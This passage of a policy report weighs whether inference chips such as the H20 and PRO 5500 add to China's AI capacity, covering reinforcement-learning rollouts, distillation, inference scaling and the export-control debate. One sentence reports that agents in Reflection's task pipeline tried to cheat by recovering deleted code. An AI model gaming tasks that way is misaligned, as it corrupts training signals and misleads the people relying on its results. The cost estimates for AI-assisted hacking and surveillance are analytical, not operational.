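Three million cards would have a combined memory bandwidth of 4.2 million TB/s. Dividing by the H20's 4.0 TB/s gives the number of H20s with the same bandwidth:

3,000,000 × 1.398 ÷ 4.0 ≈ 1.05 million

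That is about as many H20s as China had in April 2025, by IFP's estimate. The likely deliveries come to much less:

| PRO 5500 cards | Basis | H20s with the same bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000,000 | All Chinese orders | 2,100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | 1,050,000 |
| 700,000 | One buyer's projection to the end of 2027 | 245,000 |
| 150,000–300,000 | 5–10% of the three companies' orders | 52,000–105,000 |
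| 60,000 | 1% of all Chinese orders | 21,000 |

If the projection of 700,000 is right, the new cards will add about a quarter to the bandwidth that China's H20s provided in early 2025.

### Equal bandwidth, different uses

It takes 2.9 PRO 5500s to match the bandwidth of one H20. Together, those cards have 240 GB of memory, compared with the H20's 96 GB, and nearly six times its TPP if each card's TPP is just under the limit. On paper, they are closer to an H100 with three times its usual memory. They should be much better than an H20 at prefill, and they can hold the caches of many more conversations.

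But a card can't read all that memory quickly. During decode, a busy chip reads most of what it holds for every round of tokens. The time this takes is simply capacity divided by bandwidth:

H20: 96 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 24 milliseconds

PRO 5500: 84 GB ÷ 1,398 GB/s = 60 milliseconds

A full H20 can therefore give each user up to 42 tokens per second, and a full PRO 5500 only 17. An operator that promises 20 tokens per second, the standard StepFun used in its tests, has 50 milliseconds for each round. A PRO 5500 can read 70 GB in that time, so the last 14 GB of its memory is of little use for decode. The cards are better suited to work where slow replies are acceptable, such as processing documents overnight, than to a chatbot that writes a long chain of reasoning while the user waits.

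The H20 is also faster for a single conversation. With the 70-billion-weight model, one H20 can reach 57 tokens per second and one PRO 5500 can reach 20. Going faster with the PRO 5500 requires splitting each layer across several cards, which adds delays while the cards exchange data.

For mixture-of-experts models, the slow links matter more in prefill than in decode. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, and in each one a token's 7,168 numbers go to eight experts, mostly on other cards, and eight sets of results come back. With one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, each card sends and receives about 10 MB per token it handles. PCIe could carry that for about 6,400 tokens per second. Ant Group's H20s never exceeded 714 tokens per second per chip in decode, so a PRO 5500's link could easily handle decode traffic. In prefill, the H20s processed about 2,060 tokens per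 second each. A PRO 5500, with twice the arithmetic speed, might process 4,100, and the exchanges would then occupy the link well over half the time. A model of this size needs at least nine cards, which may have to be split between computers, and connections between computers are often slower than PCIe.

The cards also use a lot of electricity. ServerNews lists the PRO 5500's maximum power draw as 600 watts, compared with 400 for an H20. Three million PRO 5500s would draw up to 1.8 gigawatts before cooling, while the 1.05 million H20s with the same total bandwidth would draw about 0.4 gigawatts.

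## Inference chips in the training of reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers teach them to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of this training is decode, so a chip that seems suitable only for running models can also help train them.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical run, in which the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights on maths and coding problems.

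The model first writes several attempts at each task, known as rollouts. In Prime Intellect's run, it wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 rollouts. Software then scores them, for instance by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. The trainer compares each rollout's score with those of other attempts at the same problem and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Prime Intellect did this in eight updates of 512 rollouts each. The new weights then go to the chips that generate the rollouts, and the process repeats.

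| Stage | Work | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rollouts | Decode, with some prefill | Memory bandwidth for decode, arithmetic for prefill |
| Scoring | Running tests, sometimes a second model | Mostly ordinary processors |
| Updating the weights | Forward and backward passes | Arithmetic and links between chips |
| Sending out new weights | Copying data | The network |

The amount of prefill depends on the task. A model that answers a maths problem reads a short question and then writes at length. A model that repairs software works as an agent, repeatedly running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 30 to 50 such turns for SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Each turn adds text for the model to read.

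The company Reflection saw the same thing when it trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model read more new text than it wrote during much of the run, even though caches covered over 94% of its input.

### How much time goes on writing

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) and *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) both apply the usual counts to reinforcement learning: 2 operations per weight to write a token and 6 to learn from it. Learning therefore takes three times as much arithmetic, but decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Suppose the chip uses 5% of its capacity when writing and 40% when learning. The relative times per weight and token are then

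writing: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40

learning: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

and writing takes 40 ÷ 55, or 73%, of the chip time.

This estimate assumes that the same kind of chip handles both generation and training, and that the model is trained once on every token it generates. It also leaves out the time spent reading prompts, scoring, copying weights and waiting. If the developer discarded half of the rollouts, generating tokens would take 84% of the time.

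The result is sensitive to the 5%. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts arithmetic use at about 10% when generating tokens and 30–50% in training. The LMSYS test of DeepSeek's model on H100s also works out at about 10% of peak 8-bit arithmetic during decode. On H20s, Ant Group's best result for DeepSeek-R1 comes to 18%, because the H20 has so little arithmetic to leave idle. With learning still at 40%, the shares are:

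| Arithmetic in use while writing | Basis | Share of chip time spent writing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Assumption above | 73% |
| 10% | DeepSeek's model on H100s | 57% |
| 18% | DeepSeek-R1 on H20s | 43% |

On an H20, training on the generated text can therefore take longer than generating it. Epoch AI assumes that chips use 5–20% of their arithmetic capacity across reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training. Weighted by time, the 5% and 40% in the first calculation average 8 ÷ 55, or about 15%, which is within the range for reinforcement learning.

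Published measurements mostly lie between 50% and 70%. Four of them come from *SRT* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) and *SortedRL* (2026). All four papers propose ways to make rollouts more efficient, which is a reason to test in settings where rollouts are slow.

| Source | Model | Share spent on rollouts | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SRT* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65% of time | Average of four training algorithms |
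| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B | 64% of time | First 20 steps, range 58–71% |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | At least 50% of time | Four A40 cards |
| *SortedRL* | Not specified | Up to 70% of resources | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 54% of time | Software repair on 32 H800s |

In the software repair test, generating text took 54% of the time, updating the weights took 23%, and starting the test environments took 15%. Generating text took 70% of the time spent on the first two tasks (54 ÷ 77). When some environments failed to start properly, the average step grew from 366 to 513 seconds, a delay that a faster chip would not have reduced.

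These measurements count some waiting time as writing time. *EfficientRollout* tracked one step with Llama 3.1-8B in which 99% of the answers were finished within 30 seconds and the last one took 123 seconds. Fast memory reduces the time needed to write that last answer, but the chips that have already finished sit idle until it is done.

Newer systems avoid much of the waiting by generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time, so the two jobs no longer need the same kind of chip. Reflection's median rollout took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. Its generation chips load new weights in about 12 seconds and continue with half-finished rollouts. The drawback is that the model learns from slightly outdated rollouts, on average five versions old.

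### Systems that divide the work between chips

In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran rollouts on H20s and updates on H800s. They compared clusters that cost roughly the same to rent, such as 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each, by training models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights on maths problems. The mixed clusters trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone.

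A rollout token cost 2.72 times as much on the H800 as on the H20, while a training token cost 3.12 times as much on the H20 as on the H800. The H20's advantage in rollout comes from its lower price, which Yan and colleagues put at $1.85 an hour, compared with $5.28 for the H800. The cost figures imply that an H20 generated rollout tokens about 95% as fast as an H800 for 35% of the price. The same calculation makes the H800 about nine times as fast in training.

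That gap is bigger than the three to seven H20s per H800 estimated in the section on the H20. Yan and colleagues found that even five H20s trained more slowly than one H800, although by their figures the two match in arithmetic. They attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating many chips. Their servers exchanged data at only 5 GB/s, so a better network would probably narrow the gap. When the work was divided between the two types of chip, sending new weights from one to the other took 13.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone.

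Gao and colleagues, including engineers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, found that H800s are better than H20s for some rollouts. They compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On maths problems with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s took 49–79% as long as the H800s. In FrozenLake, a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took as little as 53% as long as the H20s, because the model repeatedly had to read new text.

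Their system, RollArt, therefore sends each type of task to the chip that suits it. With 32 H800s reserved for updates, Gao and colleagues tried three sets of chips for the rollouts, again at similar cost. The fastest set was still mostly H800s, with 64 of them and 24 H20s. It was 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as 72 H800s and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as 208 H20s.

They also split individual rollouts, running prefill on H800s and decode on H20s. This saved 3–5% of the time for a dense model and rather more for a mixture-of-experts model. Alibaba has since used RollArt on more than 3,000 chips to train a large model for its coding product Qoder, with five chips generating rollouts for every one updating weights.

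A company can also borrow the chips that serve its model to users and run rollouts on them, as *ROSE* (2026) describes. An inspector of such a cluster would find ordinary serving equipment, running ordinary serving software for much of the work.

Prime Intellect went further and used volunteers' computers. A central cluster did the updates and sent out 62 GB of weights, which took 14 minutes on average. The volunteers returned rollouts with a numerical fingerprint of the computation. To detect cheating, trusted machines processed the finished text and checked the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the text again because it needs only prefill. Jaghouar and colleagues say gaming cards can do the volunteers' part, though a single RTX 5090 could not hold this model at full size.

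The rollouts took 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as the updates. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so if that ratio counts operations actually performed, the volunteers' machines must have generated 12 to 14 tokens for every one used in training. Discarding tasks that were too easy or too hard could explain some of the difference.

The gains were small. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on the 2025 edition hardly changed. The starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The experiment therefore shows that scattered chips can supply rollouts, but it is weak evidence that they can produce a much better model. For the successor, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect ran reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200s.

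### How much of training is reinforcement learning

The more of a model's training consists of reinforcement learning, the more an inference chip can contribute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pre-training, after which the focus shifted to reinforcement learning on top of an existing model. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months all of OpenAI's improvements came from later stages of training.

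Actual shares are harder to find, and Epoch AI describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. Reflection has published some of the most detailed figures. It pre-trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 21.9 days. It then ran reinforcement learning for about four weeks, using up to 1,920 chips to update the model and up to 8,576 to generate text.

| Stage | Chips | Days | Chip-days | Share |
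|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6,144 | 21.9 | 134,600 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 1,920 | 28 | 53,800 | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning, writing | 8,576 | 28 | 240,100 | 56% |

By this estimate, reinforcement learning took about two-thirds of the chip time, and generating rollouts alone took more than half. The estimate is probably somewhat high because it assumes the maximum number of chips ran for all four weeks. It also leaves out shorter training stages and experiments. The share would be lower if measured in operations, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when generating text.

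Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, is another example. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor put more computation into reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. This claim is second-hand, and a company that builds on an existing base model has good reason to spend its own money on the later stage.

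*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates what share of a fixed amount of computation should go to reinforcement learning for the best result in small models. The ideal share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. The trend is upward, but it can't give a precise figure for large models such as Beam, which uses 23.4 billion weights for each token.

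Reinforcement learning thus seems to have grown from a minor addition into a stage comparable with pre-training, at least in chip time. There isn't enough public evidence to determine the ratio between the two at the largest closed developers.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Models also generate text used to train other models. In April 2025, IFP gave this as one of its reasons for controlling inference chips, alongside reinforcement learning. It proposed either restricting data-centre chips packaged with HBM that would itself need a licence, or adding memory bandwidth to the existing thresholds.

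Somala describes a feedback loop in which a reasoning model writes high-quality examples, developers use them to improve a base model, and the better base model becomes a better reasoning model. Similarly, Reflection had an earlier version of its own model write worked solutions, then used the good ones to prepare Beam for reinforcement learning.

Reflection also used models to create tasks. An agent would remove a feature and its tests from a working program, and the task was to rebuild the feature. Other agents tried to cheat by recovering the deleted code. Reflection kept nearly one million tasks out of several million candidates of all kinds.

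Existing H20s could write a great deal of such data. At Ant Group's 714 tokens per second, 1,000 H20s would produce a trillion tokens in

10¹² ÷ (714 × 1,000) ≈ 1.4 million seconds,

or about 16 days. That is 4% of the 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's pre-training. Quality is another matter, and a developer may have to discard much of the output.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest form the teacher writes text and the student learns from it as from any other text. If the teacher has ten times as many weights as the student, writing takes 20 operations for every 6 that go into learning. With the earlier 5% and 40%, the relative times are

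writing: 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400

learning: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

so writing takes 96% of the chip time. (The share falls if the student studies the text more than once or if several students share it.)

When a developer distils its own teacher model, generating the teacher's text is almost ideal work for an inference chip. If the developer instead pays for access to another company's model, the teacher runs on that company's chips. The developer then needs hardware only to train the student, so a limit on the memory bandwidth it can buy would do little to stop the distillation.

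Reflection used a different form of distillation to combine two specialised versions of Beam, one trained for reasoning and agent work and the other for safety and conversation. At each step, the student generated eight attempts at each of 512 tasks. For every token, it was then trained to match the probabilities a teacher assigned to all possible next tokens. Because the student generates the text and the teacher only processes it once it is finished, an inference chip suits the student's part better than the teacher's.

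### Where fast arithmetic is still necessary

Those who want to restrict only training chips can reply that all these methods still need fast arithmetic at some stage. In the Beam estimate, pre-training and updates account for 44% of the chip time. A developer with plenty of inference chips but no training chips would struggle with that part, so a shortage of arithmetic-rich chips would still hold the developer back.

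The comparison by Yan and colleagues supports this. At equal cost, training was up to 1.5 times slower without H20s than on the mixed cluster, and up to 2.76 times slower without H800s. Their models were small, but the H800s were clearly harder to replace. RollArt's best mix, which had far more H800s than H20s, suggests the same for agent tasks.

The objection is weaker for a developer that can skip pre-training. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a published model, and anyone can now download Beam. A developer starting from such a model needs fast arithmetic mainly for updates, which used one in six chips in Alibaba's production run and fewer than one in five in Reflection's.

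Slower chips can also do the updates if there are enough of them. If a run needs five H20s for writing and one H800 for updates, the developer could replace the H800 with nine more H20s, for a total of 14, based on the nine-to-one ratio implied by Yan and colleagues' costs. That nearly triples the number of H20s, and coordinating them would be difficult in a large run, but the largest buyers of H20s could still manage it.

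Some researchers are trying to do without the backward pass. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) tests slightly altered copies of a model and moves the weights towards the changes that score well. For rollouts of equal length, this takes a quarter as much computation per rollout as the usual method. On a set of 400 maths problems it needed twice as many rollouts, so it used about half as much computation in total. If the method worked for large models, nearly all of reinforcement learning would be inference, but the published tests are much too small to show whether it does.

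Pre-training is harder to avoid over several years, because reinforcement learning builds on what the base model can already do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that extra pre-training was the better use of computation when the total budget was low. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has solved the problems that had held back its pre-training, so it can again improve its models through both pre-training and reinforcement learning. A country short of arithmetic-rich chips could keep improving the base models it has, but it would fall behind as others pre-trained better ones, unless the developers of those better models published the weights.

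## How much danger comes from the capacity to run models

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, but an operator can also get better work out of a finished model by using more computation each time it runs. OpenAI drew wide attention to this in September 2024 with o1, whose maths scores rose the longer it reasoned, and DeepSeek's R1 followed a few months later. Today's agents work for hours or days. A country that can't train the best models might therefore make up some of the difference with a large stock of chips for running the models it has.

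### Longer thinking, more attempts and more agents

A model can work on one problem for longer by trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. Each step depends on the one before, so this work needs fast memory for each sequence. Ant Group served each user of a busy H20 at 21 tokens per second, a rate at which a million tokens take 13 hours. LMSYS ran a larger model on eight H20s with a single conversation and reached 271 tokens per second, which cuts the time to about an hour.

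An operator can instead make many attempts at the same problem and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of solving it at least once. Attempts at the same problem often fail for the same reason, so the real gain is usually smaller. The operator also needs a way to recognise a right answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes and hard for a business plan. This work requires hardware with high total throughput. The chips can batch the attempts, and it doesn't matter much if each one is slow.

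Many agents working at once, whether on separate jobs or on parts of a shared one, also need throughput. They use more memory because each has its own cache, and they need ordinary processors to run programs and tests. But agents exchange only text, so the chips running different agents don't need fast links between them. Somala argues that this suits China, where many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips are really disconnected chips in different places. Such a collection is adequate for running thousands of separate agents, though poor for training a large model.

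### Measured gains from larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the broadest measurements. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests that gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of hacking challenges. Success rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last.

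Several of the institute's researchers then tested other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit as many answers as they liked, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. A third publication, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

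| Test | Tokens per attempt | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 10 million to 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved only in this range | AISI |
| Hacking challenges, task length at 80% success | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours | AISI |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million to 10 million | +11.7 percentage points | McFadyen and colleagues |
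| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | +11.9 percentage points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | +1.3 percentage points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | +0.3 percentage points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | +0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |

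These budgets count both the text a model reads and the text it writes. The FrontierMath result is shaky because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. The two software tests show little gain partly because testers already give models large budgets. AISI finds that raising the budget from a lower starting point of 1 million tokens to 10 million improves performance on these two tests by about 25%.

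On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. The results for Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation, since models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't.

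AISI also compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. The two rise roughly in proportion, though AISI's rough guide is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

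Testers often report the score at which using more tokens stops helping. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, points out that this score isn't well defined if performance never levels off. All ten models in the hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time because, it says, success rates without a cap are too high to calculate a time horizon.

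Older and smaller models waste much of a large budget of thinking tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models from 2025, each with 32 billion weights, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Both did best at about 12,000 tokens and got worse after that.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, using ten runs raised the average score from 42% to 61%, and the ten runs were already ahead at about 219,000 tokens in total. On FrontierMath, they pulled ahead only at 9 to 10 million tokens, and then by less than three points. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one.

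On hard problems, the newest models get more from one long run than from several short ones. That makes speed per sequence, and therefore memory bandwidth, more valuable, which favours the H20 over cards such as the PRO 5500.

### How far running can replace training

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a rule of thumb for trading one against the other in February 2025. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), where Ord's essay appeared,

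effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model is trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation. The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but this model's training computation is too low to trigger them.

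The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds almost the same exchange rate. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute. At that rate, cutting it by a factor of 100 would require about 630 times as much. The paper also finds that models trained with more compute score higher at every level of inference compute, so the best performance still requires large amounts of both.

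In October 2025 Ord published a more cautious version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. It leaves out the formula and keeps only the range that the first essay gave alongside it: ten times the inference can be worth three to ten times the pre-training. The gains often level off once inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. In February Ord described longer running as "breaking" the use of training thresholds, but he now says it will "complicate" them. He now sees a case for keeping the thresholds, since the models with the most training also benefit from running longer. He adds that chip export controls are likely to become less effective, because many more suppliers can provide the capacity to run a model than can train one.

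The same month, Ord estimated in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from thinking longer. He compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably built on. On hard maths problems, the total gain was 34 percentage points. Reinforcement learning accounted for 6 of them when both models used the same number of tokens, and up to 30 times as much thinking accounted for the other 28, or 82% of the gain. On two other tests, extra thinking accounted for 63% and 92%. If that held in general, each improvement would make models need more computation to run, and the country with more capacity to run them would have a growing advantage.

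Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes the last step. Models use more tokens partly because people now give them bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. If a task takes a person twice as long and the model twice as many tokens, the model's cost relative to a human worker's stays the same. Redwood illustrated the argument with invented data, but AISI's later finding that token use rises roughly with the time a person would need supports it. The disagreement is about cost, and on either view longer tasks use more of a country's chip capacity.

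### How many agents 100,000 H20s could run

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a recent project that used many agents. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, and the agents' job was to rewrite a version of that proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after they began using a shared map of which theorems depended on which others. Dozens of agents then completed the work in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. They wrote about six billion tokens:

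6 billion ÷ (11 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6,300 tokens per second

An H20 can generate about 700 tokens per second with one of DeepSeek's large models. Nine H20s could therefore match the agents' total output, if Anthropic's model is no harder to run than DeepSeek's and we ignore the computation needed to read input. They couldn't match each agent's speed. If there were 50 agents, each generated about 126 tokens per second, six times the 21 that a user of a busy H20 gets. At that slower speed, 50 agents would need 66 days. Three hundred agents could finish in 11 days, but only if the proof could be divided into 300 parts and worked on at the same time.

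A similar calculation gives a rough figure for a large stock of chips. It assumes that

- all 100,000 H20s have 96 GB of memory and run a model of DeepSeek-R1's size at the speeds Ant Group measured
- 90% of them are working at any time
- agents read one new token for every token they write, which occupies a quarter of the working chips and leaves about 68,000 for writing
- each of those chips serves 32 agents at 21 tokens per second
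- agents never wait for a tool or for one another

68,000 × 32 ≈ 2.2 million agents

The most doubtful assumption is that agents' contexts are as short as the prompts in Ant Group's measurements, which were about 4,000 tokens. An agent that has worked for hours may have 100,000 tokens in context, which take up about 3.6 GB of cache for this model. When 16 chips share the weights, the weights fill about 44 GB of each chip's memory, and the remaining 52 GB has room for perhaps 12 such agents. With that many on a chip, DeepSeek's arithmetic-heavy attention alone takes 75 milliseconds per token, and each agent slows to about 10 tokens per second.

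An operator who wants results quickly could instead give each agent eight chips, as LMSYS did. That requires the 141 GB version of the H20.

| Setting | Agents | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chips per agent | 8,500 | 271 | 2.3 million |
| 12 agents per chip, 100,000 tokens of context | 810,000 | 10 | 8 million |
| 32 agents per chip, short context | 2.2 million | 21 | 46 million |

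So the answer ranges from under ten thousand to over two million, depending on how fast each agent must run and how much it must keep in memory. The choice of model matters less. LMSYS ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than twice the size of R1, with 32 conversations per chip at 22 tokens per second, though on the 141 GB version of the chip.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they can do. Ord points out that if a model reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. By MIRI's exchange rate, an operator who uses a model with a tenth of the training, and compensates by running it longer, would get the work of about 87,000 agents out of 2.2 million. Better models have the opposite effect. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5 achieves similar performance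 with 26% fewer compute steps on average, in which case the same chips could do about 35% more work.

### The dispute over selling inference chips

When IFP called for a ban in April 2025, Chinese companies had 1.3 million H20s on order, 13 times the stock in the calculation above. IFP estimated that the order would more than double the number in China. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so each H20 for China took manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer. The government has since accepted this reasoning, at least on paper, in the certification its January 2026 rule requires of exporters.

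Somala's best argument is that a chip soon becomes too slow for training the largest models but stays useful for running them, so each year of sales adds to a lasting stock. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old still gives 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance. Events have supported this argument, as LMSYS's engineers were still doubling the performance of H20s in August 2026, more than a year after the first licence requirement.

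The argument also weakens the case for a ban, as Somala partly concedes. China already has many A100s, A800s and H800s, and Huawei makes its own chips, so a ban on H20s would slow the growth of China's capacity to run models but not stop it.

Somala adds that Chinese companies run models more efficiently. With a fifteenth of the hardware and 30 times the efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. This is the weakest part of the case, because the efficiency figure is rounded from a single comparison, between R1 and OpenAI's o1, and because DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too.

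Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* makes the most careful argument for selling inference chips to China. American controls had aimed to stop China from developing the most advanced models and had left its wider economy alone. China plans to use AI throughout that economy, which takes a lot of inference. Beijing would therefore see a ban on inference chips as an attack on its growth, and might respond by sabotaging American projects, restricting exports of rare materials or speeding up its plans for Taiwan. Leicht reasons that the United States, if it is ahead, has little to gain from provoking a rival into drastic action.

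One reply to Leicht is that every H20 used for inference frees another chip in China for training, so the United States should limit China's total computing power. Leicht answers that China would see such a limit as an attack on its economy, whatever its stated purpose. Another reply is that American companies could rent out H20s from data centres abroad. Leicht likes this idea but doubts that China would rely on computers that a foreign government could switch off.

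Leicht ends undecided, troubled most by the objection that China could use imported H20s at home and export Huawei's chips, which would compete with American ones around the world.

Leicht overstates one premise, that a country with only H20s would lack the silicon to build a competitive frontier model. If three to seven H20s can replace one H800 in training, 1.3 million H20s equal roughly 190,000 to 430,000 H800s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Coordinating so many slow chips would be hard, but the country would have enough silicon.

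The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, which is also awkward for Leicht's case. It would have been unlikely to do so if it thought its economic plans depended on the chip. Leicht attributes this partly to Washington's changes of mind, and thinks Chinese companies were buying Nvidia chips for short-term reasons that their government considered a mistake.

Nvidia objected that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. Leicht adds that Chinese companies put less effort into adapting their software to Huawei's chips as long as they use Nvidia's. IFP replies that Huawei couldn't fill the gap. In 2025, IFP put Huawei's best chip, the 910C, at about 60% of the H100's inference performance and estimated that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts to make about one million 910Cs. American law allows officials to treat a control as pointless if a foreign product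 is comparable and available "in sufficient quantities", and IFP argues that the 910C didn't meet the quantity requirement.

That reply holds for a few years at most. Leicht expects Chinese factories to meet domestic demand eventually, whatever the United States sells. The two sides are therefore arguing over whether a temporary shortage is worth more to the United States than a few more years of Chinese dependence on Nvidia.

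### A few chips or a national stock

Some harms require only one success. Ord's revision gives the example of someone who wants the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person doesn't need to serve a model to millions of users and can use 100,000 times the usual computation on a few questions. Running models for longer also makes more of them good enough for the purpose.

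The cost of doing this can be small. In AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At StepFun's rental price of $0.80 an hour, $10 pays for 12.5 hours on one H20, so a server with eight of them could make about 15 such attempts a day. This estimate treats the price of a commercial model as the cost of the chips, so it probably overstates the chip time. Building something substantial costs more, though still not much for an organisation. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini spent $20,000 on 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux.

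Many attackers wouldn't need chips of their own, because they can use a model that runs on its provider's computers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no expertise can solve a set of test hacking challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Limits on chip sales don't affect such a person, but the provider's safeguards and checks on customers might. A model with published weights has no provider to check its users, and eight H20s can run one as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

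Running costs matter more to an attacker with many targets. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a security company that worked with AISI on the hacking tests, argues that a model may have a skill but use it unreliably. The barrier is then the expected cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

At $10 an attempt and a 10% success rate, each success costs $100, and a thousand successes cost $100,000. That would pay for 100 H20s for 52 days. Real targets have defenders, so the cost would be higher, but even ten times as much would take only 1,000 chips over the same period, or 1% of the stock in the agent calculation.

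Total capacity is decisive when the harm grows with the number of people or tasks it covers. For example, a government might want a model to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people. At Ant Group's prefill speed, one H20 reads about 178 million tokens a day, so the job would take about 5,600 H20s. This work is nearly all prefill, so a limit on memory bandwidth would hardly affect it, and graphics cards would do it better than H20s.

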